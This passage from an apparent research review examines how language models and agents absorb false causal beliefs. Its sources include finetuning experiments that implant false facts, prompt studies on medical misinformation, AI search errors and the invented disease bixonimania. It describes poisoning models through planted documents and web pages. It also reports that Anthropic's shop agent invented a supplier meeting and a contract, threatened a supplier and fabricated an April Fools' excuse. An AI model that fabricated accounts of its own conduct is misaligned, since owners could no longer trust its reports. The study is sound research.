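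Despite the low starting figure, the original model often went along with the false facts, but it nearly always said that they came from the prompt. If an agent writes "according to the notes provided, rice dries phones" in its plan, its owner can see where the idea came from and object, although the agent may still buy the rice. After the training, models more often presented the false claims as their own knowledge, and sometimes invented authorities to support them.

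The model held the claims less firmly than those implanted by ordinary synthetic document finetuning. It gave them up more readily when a user contradicted it, and it still cited the prompt far more often in practical tasks such as debugging code. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning its source. A separate analysis of the model's internal activity found few signs that it treated the statements as false. Sutradhar and Roger also observed that models act on a false fact more often when it is told as a story, which is how most people pass on home remedies.

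### From sincere documents to jokes

These experiments differ from ordinary training in ways that make a model more likely to retain false claims. In the work on cake temperatures, half of the training text was about a single claim, none of it contradicted the claim, and the training came after the developers had finished post-training. The web has many pages about drying wet phones in rice, but they are a tiny part of the training data, some contain arguments against the trick, and post-training may later correct the belief. A rate from these experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents act on real myths. The experiments do show that training on documents alone can give a model a false belief that it uses when it writes a plan, and that the belief can persist through a good deal of argument.

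This evidence applies fairly directly to misconceptions, because people who hold a misconception also write about it sincerely. It applies less directly to folklore, because the synthetic documents rarely hedge the way "my grandmother swore by rice" does. Famous names had only a weak effect, which suggests that the grandmother's lack of credentials won't keep the model from learning the belief. Her everyday language might help a little. The lack of a direct claim might also help, since direct statements helped make the training effective.

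Jokes resemble the documents in these experiments even less. In a document about Sheeran's gold medal with a notice on top, everything below the notice is written to convince, whereas a satirical story shows signs of satire throughout, and a model has to take them into account to predict the next line. That might teach it to keep the content separate from what it treats as fact, much as the instruction to pretend did. Most jokes also lack the repetition across thousands of different articles that made the false documents effective. Many rest on absurd claims, which are among those that models absorb least firmly.

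However, this protection depends on the claim being absurd. A model that rejects the rice ward in the spoof hospital story may still accept the plausible claim that rice dries phones. To test this, researchers could write the claim about rice as earnest advice, as a family saying and as a joke, and train a separate copy of the same model on each version. They could then give each copy a shopping account, ask it to fix a wet phone, and see whether it buys rice.

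## Experiments that put data and false claims in the prompt

An agent also picks up causal beliefs while it works, from the records and web pages that end up in its prompt. Researchers can study this without training a model, by writing the prompt themselves and checking what the model concludes. Three models from 2024 were given patient records in which a medicine made no difference, and they usually rated the medicine as at least somewhat effective. Models given false medical claims accepted far more of those in hospital notes than of those in forum posts, although the two sources contained different claims. In nearly all of these experiments, the models only give a judgement. The exception is a game in which they decide what to try on a machine.

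### Forty percent with the pill, forty percent without

Suppose that 100 patients take a pill and another 100 do not:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the pill** | 40 | 60 |
| **Took no pill** | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the relationship with ΔP, the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = P(recovered | pill) − P(recovered | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

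This is a null contingency: the outcome is equally common with and without the supposed cause. Someone who hears only from the 40 people in the top left cell, who took the pill and got better, may well conclude that it works. Psychologists call this mistake an illusion of causality. Stories about rice come mostly from the same cell. To calculate ΔP for rice, a reader would also need to know about phones that died in rice and phones that dried on a counter, which people have less reason to write about.

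The pill could still work even if ΔP is zero. If doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients, only 20 percent of whom would have recovered without it, then it doubled their chances of recovery. But the table alone is no reason to think it works.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 lists of patient records. Each list showed which of 20 to 100 patients had received a treatment and which had recovered. In every list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment (a null contingency). Some treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever or acupuncture for back pain. Others had placeholder or invented names, such as "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn". The model played a doctor or a medical researcher and had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100 with only a number.

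| | Median rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count every rating above 0 as an illusion of causality. This is too strict for paracetamol, because information from training that it lowers fevers justifies a rating above 0. However, the invented treatments got ratings at least as high as the real ones, so training information about real medicines cannot explain the result.

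The scale probably inflated the ratings. It labels 50 as "quite effective", so a model that picks the midpoint because it is unsure appears to believe in the treatment. It also has no values for a harmful treatment, so any doubt about the effect can only push the rating up. Some doubt is reasonable, because with 50 patients in each group, a treatment that raises the recovery rate by 10 points could easily show no difference. A careful doctor might therefore answer 5 or 10, but would be unlikely to answer 75.

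The models also had no chance to count the cases in each list. An agent that can run code could quickly compute ΔP, if it tried to. The ratings therefore reflect a model's quick impression of a list. Carro and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same lists for comparison.

### A broken mirror and a headline

In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested models on 100 superstitions from the web, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt stated the belief and added two invented testimonies from believers. In the mirror example, the bad luck seemed to begin before the mirror broke in one testimony and to have a more ordinary cause in the other. The model then had to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause.

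GPT-4o Mini gave an average of 57, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14. These numbers are hard to interpret because people with intact mirrors also have bad luck, so P(bad luck | broken mirror) should be above zero even if the superstition has no influence on a model's answer. Measuring how much the broken mirror changes a model's estimate would require asking about bad luck both with and without it.

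In a third task, the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations from a website that collects them. When they wrote as journalists, 35.4 percent of GPT-4o Mini's headlines stated or suggested a causal link, compared with 28.9 percent of Gemini's and 17.5 percent of Claude's. An earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22 percent of press releases written by people. In one of the paper's sample headlines, clean air in Hilo drives a craving for avocado toast. Such a headline may just be playful, as a human journalist's would be, so the headlines are weak evidence that the models treat the correlations as causal. They could still mislead another model that reads them without the abstracts.

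### Finding out how a machine works

In the tests with patient records, the models were given the data, but an agent can sometimes collect its own. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this, using a text version of a game that psychologists play with children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any single blicket is enough under the OR rule, while the AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together.

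At each step the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and learned whether the light was on. It could take up to 32 steps or stop early, and then had to say which objects were blickets. With eight objects there are 2⁸ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so 512 hypotheses in all. If they all start out equally likely, the information gained from an observation is

log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

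An observation that cuts 512 hypotheses to 128 yields 2 bits of information. A simple program that always took the step with the highest expected information gain solved every game, whichever rule applied.

The language models did worse, especially with eight objects and the AND rule. They included GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller open ones. GPT-4o explored most efficiently, while DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemma 3 sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a player making random moves. An agent that only tries single objects will never light the machine under the AND rule. It could succeed by putting every object on the machine and then removing them one at a time, putting back any whose removal turns the light off.

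Poor exploration was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models the program's observations, which were enough to determine the answer, all of them improved under the AND rule. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model was nearly perfect, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR.

Adults share this preference for OR explanations, in which either cause suffices. In a version with three objects, GX-Chen and colleagues gave models evidence that a machine followed the AND rule, and then ambiguous results with new objects. Most models still favoured OR, as adults had done in an earlier experiment, whereas four-year-olds had correctly inferred AND. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this preference from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

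A wet phone resembles the AND machine, because moving air does little good if the owner keeps switching the phone on. An agent that assumes either measure is enough might order a fan without telling the owner to keep the phone off.

Here the researchers recorded the model's actual choices of what to put on the machine and when to stop. In the three-object games, models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the OR rule, while children explored about as much under either rule. The game is still very different from a shopping task, since wrong moves carry no penalty and no myth is involved. But it shows that a mistaken assumption about causes can affect which evidence an agent collects, and so whether the agent ever finds the mistake.

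The researchers also had the models write down many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose steps that would rule out as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models no longer did worse under the AND rule.

### Rules that leave no room for luck

Models do better when the prompt states the causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students who had answered the same 11 questions in an earlier experiment. Each question used a short story about the weather, the economy or society to describe two independent causes of one effect (a collider). It then gave some facts and asked for a probability between 0 and 100. The stories left out how common the causes were, so there was no correct number, and the researchers looked at patterns in the answers.

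One pattern is explaining away. Suppose that a phone won't switch on, and that the only possible reasons are a flat battery and corrosion, each of which affects half of all phones independently. If the battery turns out to be fine, corrosion is certain. If the battery is flat, that already explains the dead phone, and the chance of corrosion is 0.5 as before. The amount of explaining away is the difference:

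P(corrosion | dead, battery fine) − P(corrosion | dead, battery flat) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The students' answers showed a difference of only about 0.1, which suggests that they barely let one cause account for the effect. Most models showed a much larger difference. The students also tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, although the stories presented the causes as independent. Most models avoided this mistake, but they made it more often when the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect of these sentences on many of them, which matters for agents because their prompts usually contain irrelevant text.

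Dettki and colleagues then fitted a formula to each model's answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect happens without either of them. Most models behaved as if the stated causes were strong and b was low. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost as if a stated cause always produces the effect and nothing else ever does. The students gave more weight to causes that the story had not mentioned.

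For a wet phone, b includes the chance that it recovers by itself. Someone has to consider that possibility to recognize the rice trick as a myth. If a prompt states that rice saves phones, a model that reasons strictly from that rule may make valid inferences from a false premise. Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts did not say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the models may have assumed that only the stated causes mattered. The same assumption would be a more serious problem in an agent reading a web page.

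These results are compatible with the high ratings for useless medicines. Reasoning from a stated rule is a different skill from noticing that a list of cases supports no rule, and the models in the newer study did not need the second skill.

### Stories told backwards

Most accounts of home remedies are stories rather than tables or rules. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that models take two shortcuts when reasoning about causes in stories. They treat events that come earlier in the text as causes of those that come later, and they ignore the story and rely on what they learned in training.

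For the test of order, language models wrote stories around a known chain of events. In one story, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the text mentioned the fundraiser first. The wording made the causes explicit, and people who read a sample of 100 stories recovered the right order 98 percent of the time. GPT-4o did very well when a story told events in the order they happened and much worse when it told them in reverse, particularly when the chain was long.

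To test the influence of memory, the researchers used a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. They collected 100 stories containing a causal link that the model considered atypical, such as erosion of a stream's banks causing higher prices, and 100 stories without any atypical links. The model had to say whether, according to the story, one event caused another. The figures below are for stories made of real sentences from the web.

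| | Asked directly | Reasoning step by step | Using only the model's own list of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story fits what the model remembers | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Story conflicts with what it remembers | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first wrote out the whole chain of causes in the story, and the researchers read the answer off that chain. The model had evidently understood the stories. In a related experiment with invented stories told backwards, the advantage disappeared when the model had to answer from both the story and the chain it had written.

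A model that makes an error on this test may still have correct beliefs about the world. In one of the invented stories, lack of sleep makes a woman happier and sharper, and it is arguably sensible for a model to reject that. The same tendency to favor memory over the text is harmful when the memory is a myth and the text is right. A model that strongly associates rice with rescued phones might disregard a repairer's account of how rice ruined one. Slocum and colleagues found that this tendency was weaker when a simulated search returned a detailed account of the truth, perhaps because such a page contains direct arguments for its claim, while a story mentions its causes in passing.

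### Cold milk in a discharge note

The largest experiment with false claims in prompts comes from medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on the study, describes three collections of text:

- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that two physicians had inserted
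- 140 health myths that physicians had picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums
- invented clinical cases containing false claims, which two physicians had checked

The study used 300 of these clinical cases, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital group where much of the team works. In one discharge note, a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was advised to drink cold milk for the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's leaders, said in HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that a patient who followed this advice instead of going to an emergency room could die.

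The neutral prompt asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether any of it was medically incorrect. Ten other versions added a faulty argument, for example that many people support the claim or that a senior clinician endorses it. The models also had to say whether the text contained a logical fallacy.

Reports disagree about the size of the study. Mount Sinai's press release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts a commentary from *The Lancet*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The larger total fits the design. HCPLive reports 158,000 neutral prompts, and with 11 versions of each and two questions per version this makes

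158,000 × 11 × 2 = 3,476,000

On the neutral prompts, the models accepted 50,108 false claims, or 31.7 percent. They accepted 46.1 percent of those in discharge notes and 8.9 percent of those from forums. The overall figure depends on how many prompts came from each collection, so the separate figures are more informative.

In Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o was the most robust model, accepting 10.6 percent of the false claims, while the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45 percent, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25 percent. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late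 2026.

### What the wrapping contributed

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1 and 8.9 percent is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two collections contained different claims. The forum posts included well-known rumours and startling advice about putting garlic in the rectum. The false recommendations in the notes were new and mild, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test or dissolving a laxative in hot water. Training data may include many refutations of a popular rumour but none of a recommendation that a physician made up for the study. Science-Based Medicine reports that the researchers put the same claims into both styles, which would remove this problem, but that does not match the more detailed description of the design.

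The models accepted few of the false claims in the invented clinical cases, even though physicians had approved the cases as realistic. This is another reason to doubt that a medical setting is enough to make a claim convincing.

The ten faulty arguments allow a fairer comparison because they changed only the words around a claim. According to Medical Brief, acceptance rose to 34.6 percent when an expert supposedly endorsed the claim and to 33.9 percent when the prompt warned of dire consequences, about 3 and 2 points higher than with neutral prompts. The style of a whole document could well have a larger effect than a one-line endorsement. To measure that effect, researchers would have to write both the garlic rumour and the cold milk advice as a discharge note and as a forum post, and compare all four versions.

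Saying that many people supported the claim had the largest effect, reducing acceptance to 11.9 percent. The wording may have made the prompt read like a debunking, as with GPT-3 and the kilogram of feathers. Advocates of the rice trick often say that everyone does it, which might make a model more suspicious when its task is to check the claim.

Like the myth quizzes, the study included no true claims to help identify models that object to everything. Models showed signs of this tendency on the other question, reporting a logical fallacy in up to 62 percent of the neutral prompts. The low figure for forum posts may reflect knowledge of the myths, distrust of forums in general, or both. Including true advice in the same chatty style would have helped separate these explanations.

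### When a forum is right

If models do give less weight to forum text, this helps keep many jokes out of their plans. A joke recommending glue as a pizza topping is likely to appear in a forum, in casual language, and a model that discounts such posts can leave the glue out of a plan without detecting the joke.

The protection fails when the claim is repeated elsewhere, for example when a content writer rewrites a forum joke as a list of household tips. It also doesn't help with satire and sincere misconceptions that were professionally worded from the start.

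A model that judged advice about wet phones by style alone would trust the accountants' columnist, who was wrong, and ignore the correct instructions on Apple's forum.

The Lancet study tested judgement under favourable conditions, because the neutral prompt told the model to look for errors. A model that fails to flag the advice to drink cold milk has not yet recommended it to anyone, although Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes the tools as passing false information along. An agent that turns discharge notes into shopping lists would not be told to look for errors, and could add milk to the basket.

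Unlike the models in these tests, an agent with a search tool can look for a second source. A reliable second document helped in the SMeL test, but the researchers supplied it, and a search agent has to decide for itself whether to keep looking. A fair test would place a false or satirical page among ordinary search results, give the agent a task that never mentions the claim, and record which pages it opens and what it buys. Models in the blicket game stopped early when the OR rule seemed to fit. If a search agent similarly stops at the first page that offers a remedy, a correct page further down the results will not help.

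## Cases from deployed systems

Search companies run systems that turn web pages into advice for the public. Since 2024, these systems have recommended eating rocks, warned people about an eye disease that a researcher had made up, and called a journalist a champion hot-dog eater. They only gave answers, and people still had to decide whether to act on them. An AI shopkeeper that Anthropic ran in its own office could act on its own decisions. It lost money on metal cubes after a playful request, though the loss seems to have come from its pricing rather than from the joke. We know about all of these cases because somebody noticed them or set them up, so they can show how a joke gets into an answer but not how often that happens.

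### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short answers, written by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results. Within weeks, users were sharing absurd answers, and Google explained the errors in a blog post. The feature runs a search and is supposed to use only information that the top results support, so the bad advice mostly came from retrieved pages rather than the model's memory.

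In one notorious answer, to the question "How many rocks should I eat?", the overview cited geologists at Berkeley and recommended at least one small rock per day, as the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The advice apparently came from an article in The Onion, according to *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024).

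Google blamed a data void, meaning that there was very little good content on the topic. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, but a company that makes geology software had republished the satirical article on its website, and the overview linked to that page. A geology company seems a good source on rocks, so anyone judging the page by its host would have been misled. The question also assumes that people should eat some rocks, much as Phare's satire questions assume that an invented event took place.

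People who wanted to stop cheese sliding off their pizza were told to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. This is an ordinary cooking problem that plenty of serious pages must cover, so a data void does not explain the answer. Google traced answers like this one to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums, which it otherwise values for first-hand information. For an agent, this case is more worrying than the one about eating rocks, because users are much more likely to ask for help with dinner.

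The glue joke also differs from the rice trick in that its causal claim may well be true, since glue probably would hold the cheese in place. The plan is bad because of glue's other effects on the pizza, which the joke leaves unstated. A model that checked only whether the remedy works would accept the plan.

Some of the worst examples were fake. Google said that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, including some about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, and that those overviews never appeared. It had an obvious interest in saying so. It suggested that people run the searches themselves, but once it had begun changing the system, new searches could not settle whether the earlier screenshots were real.

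Neither Google nor Roytburg mentions anyone who ate rocks on the feature's advice.

### Satire after the fixes

Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on satire and humour, restrictions on forum posts that could mislead, and no overviews for some kinds of questions. Most of these changes affect which pages reach the model or whether an overview appears. They do not show that the model became better at recognizing a joke, and an agent that uses a different search tool would not benefit from them.

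Roytburg relays a report from The Verge that the feature briefly kept recommending glue after the advice was debunked. When asked how much glue to add, it cited a news article about the fiasco. Fortune reporters who tried similar searches got no overview. iFixit had also worried that debunking a myth could reinforce it, conceding that its article against the rice trick would help link wet phones to rice.

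On 1 April 2025, the Welsh journalist Ben Black searched for his old April Fools' stories and found a Google AI overview that presented one of them as real, as he told the BBC in *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. In the 2020 story, he had written that the town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank that same afternoon, but a national news site picked it up the next day and left it online. A site for learner drivers also repeated the claim, and it appeared below the overview in his screenshot. Black could not correct these copies, so a system that searched the web could find the claim without the label.

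Later that month, Willison (2025) typed in a phrase he had just invented, "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", followed by the word "meaning". The overview explained it as a saying about how well-meaning people cannot stop large disasters. Google had said nearly a year earlier that it had improved its detection of nonsensical questions. The error came from the question's assumption that the saying existed. It did not come from a joke, since there was no page about the swan to find.

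In February 2026, Germain tested the feature deliberately by publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. This topic was also a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search figures for it show a flat line.

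Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. During his interview with Scientific American, the host searched for them and got an overview praising a Portland sergeant who used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents. A city official trying to make junctions safer could in principle act on the causal claim that hoops reduce accidents.

A rival journalist, Katie Notopoulos, then published an article naming herself the champion, but the AI answer she was trying to change still gave the title to Germain. He thinks this was because his claim had more support online, including a BBC article in which he had repeated the claim while saying it was false.

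These cases show that satire and hoaxes could still reach AI Overviews in 2025 and 2026, at least on topics that few people write about. They leave open whether the feature now handles well-known satirical sites better than it did in 2024, because Black's story came from a local news site and Germain's from a personal one.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an alleged fraud that used a more malicious version of the same trick. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used planted text in AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The women presumably also heard his story from him, so it is hard to tell how much the overviews contributed.

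A careful reader can also come close to acting on such an answer. In Elliott (2026), *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, an investigative reporter recalls thinking, while finishing a story, that he had missed something major. The cause was a fictional website belonging to a real company. The phone numbers listed for this supposed oil storage multinational matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. An agent could make this sort of check before relying on such a site, if its instructions called for it.

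### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The team described the condition in two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

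The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The text said that the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and one of the funders was the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she expected human readers to notice these details.

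In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a disease scientists had invented to test AI, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Chris Stokel-Walker reported these examples in Nature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes the report. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the experiment became public.

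Some of the false answers are stronger evidence than others. A model could produce Copilot's remark about almost any unfamiliar medical word, just as the overview explained the saying about the swan. Gemini's answer contains the invented cause, so it must have drawn on the planted story or on a cue in the question. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which the user described symptoms and never named the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

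She attributes the result mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. This is unlikely for the earliest answers, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, and developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model. A chatbot that repeated the story in April had more likely found it through a live search. Answers from 2025 could have come from either training data or search.

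A search tool that returns a short extract may leave out the jokes in the acknowledgements. Even if a model trains on the full paper, experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Penman suggest that stating that the text is false does little to stop the model from learning the claim. The papers' academic form may also have made models more likely to accept the claims, since Omar and colleagues found that models accepted false claims much more readily in hospital notes than in forum posts.

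None of these accounts identifies a patient who changed their treatment because of the fake disease, but some researchers did treat the disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 people in India with dark circles around their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Their reference list includes the fake preprint's full title, which describes the study as having an "r-BS design".

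The invented disease fitted Banchhor and colleagues' data well. Patients with a mild form of the condition spent an average of 3.1 hours a day at a screen, and those with a severe form spent 6.6 hours. Only 11 patients had the severe form, and the study had no control group. Poor sleep could explain the difference, since people who sleep badly both look at screens more and have darker circles under their eyes. The researchers nevertheless concluded that long screen time contributes to the condition, and the fake preprint supplied a mechanism. The claim that rice draws out moisture likewise supplies a mechanism in stories about rice saving wet phones.

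The journal Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. In *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the staff no longer trust the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagree with the decision. It is unclear from the notice whether a chatbot suggested the reference to the fictitious disease, and long before chatbots existed, people copied citations without reading the papers.

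During those sixteen months, anyone who looked up bixonimania could find it in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, although she gives no before-and-after figures. An agent that sensibly looked for a second, more reputable source would have found the journal article, where the clearest sign of the joke was a single entry in the reference list.

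### The tungsten cubes

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers and order stock. The company Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and stocked the fridge. The agent's choices, unlike a chatbot's answer about rocks, therefore affected real goods and money.

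An employee light-heartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees placed similar orders, and the agent began to describe a line of "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss. Its losses on one purchase of metal cubes caused the shop's steepest fall in value.

Anthropic lists the cubes among the things the agent did fairly well, as an example of adapting to customers, and counts only the prices as a failure. Its assessment doesn't support the conclusion that the agent missed a joke.

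An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a cube costs the shop $60 and ten employees each buy one because they find it funny. The shop loses $150 if it charges $45 each and makes $150 if it charges $75. The buyers' sense of humour doesn't affect either sum. If the agent had taken the joke seriously and been wrong about demand, the cubes would have stayed in the fridge unsold.

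The agent's other mistakes also support Anthropic's reading, because they show that it was bad at pricing whether or not anyone was joking. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers.

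The joke still played some part. Anthropic's later account, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into selling at a loss. Some customers evidently enjoyed outwitting it, and an agent that understood this might have bargained harder.

The agent's beliefs are harder to determine. It may have sold the cubes below cost because it wrongly thought they were cheap, or because it cared more about pleasing customers than about profit. Anthropic speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic develops Claude, employed the customers and wrote both accounts, so outsiders must largely trust its description of the requests.

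### An excuse on April Fools' Day

The shop's agent also made an error in the opposite direction. On 31 March 2025, it reported discussing restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee objected, the agent threatened to find other suppliers, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in The Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

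After employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noted that the date was 1 April. In its notes, it described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fools' joke. It gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

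Anthropic says nobody had played a joke, and it does not understand what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. The address shows that details from comedy can turn up in an agent's sincere account of its own past, and the emails show that the agent acted on its confusion. But the agent invented most of the story, so this is poor evidence that it had learned anything from The Simpsons as fact. The excuse is more relevant because it suggests that an agent can also use a joke to explain away a real fault, which would be a problem if its owner accepted the explanation.

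### A better shop with the same customers

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Its inventory system now showed what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Some kinds of tungsten cube made a profit, especially after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them in-house.

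These profits strengthen the case that stocking cubes was reasonable. They also suggest that the agent had lacked information about costs, though there are other possible explanations, since Anthropic changed several things at once and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks among its most effective changes, and they worked without the agent getting better at recognising jokes. A similar rule could require an agent to check that a remedy works before buying it, although a web check would be unreliable if the pages it found were wrong.

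Anthropic also added a second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, to keep the shop disciplined, but it was less useful as a check. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

In another prank, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides to settle any difference from the January price. It cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. Recognizing the prank would not have supplied the legal knowledge the agents lacked.

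A vote on the chief executive's name is closer to a case of an agent taking a joke literally. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper agent announced that Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to step in to restore Seymour Cash as chief executive.

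Anthropic also handed the shop over to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who found creative ways to get things for free. Across both phases, the agent acted on playful requests and unsupported claims from customers. None of the reported pranks depended on a false belief about cause and effect, so Project Vend provides little evidence about whether an agent would act on a folk myth, such as by buying rice to dry a wet phone.

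### Why incidents give no error rate

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible. For example, one satirical article on a company's website was enough to produce advice about eating rocks. Incidents can also reveal causes of failure that a laboratory test might miss, such as a site copying a prank without its label.

Publicized cases cannot be used to estimate how common the failure is, because people choose which answers to share. Suppose a search feature gives a billion answers in a week. If one in a million repeats a joke as fact, there are 1,000 bad answers, and if one in 10,000 does, there are 100,000. Newspapers that print the 20 funniest will run the same stories in both cases. Some users also ask strange questions to get strange answers, and others fake the result.

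Incident databases have the same limitation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a public AI incident monitor, classifies the bixonimania case as an incident on the grounds that such answers can harm people. The entry has an AI-generated summary and a list of news articles, but no count of the people who asked about their eyes and got a sound answer.

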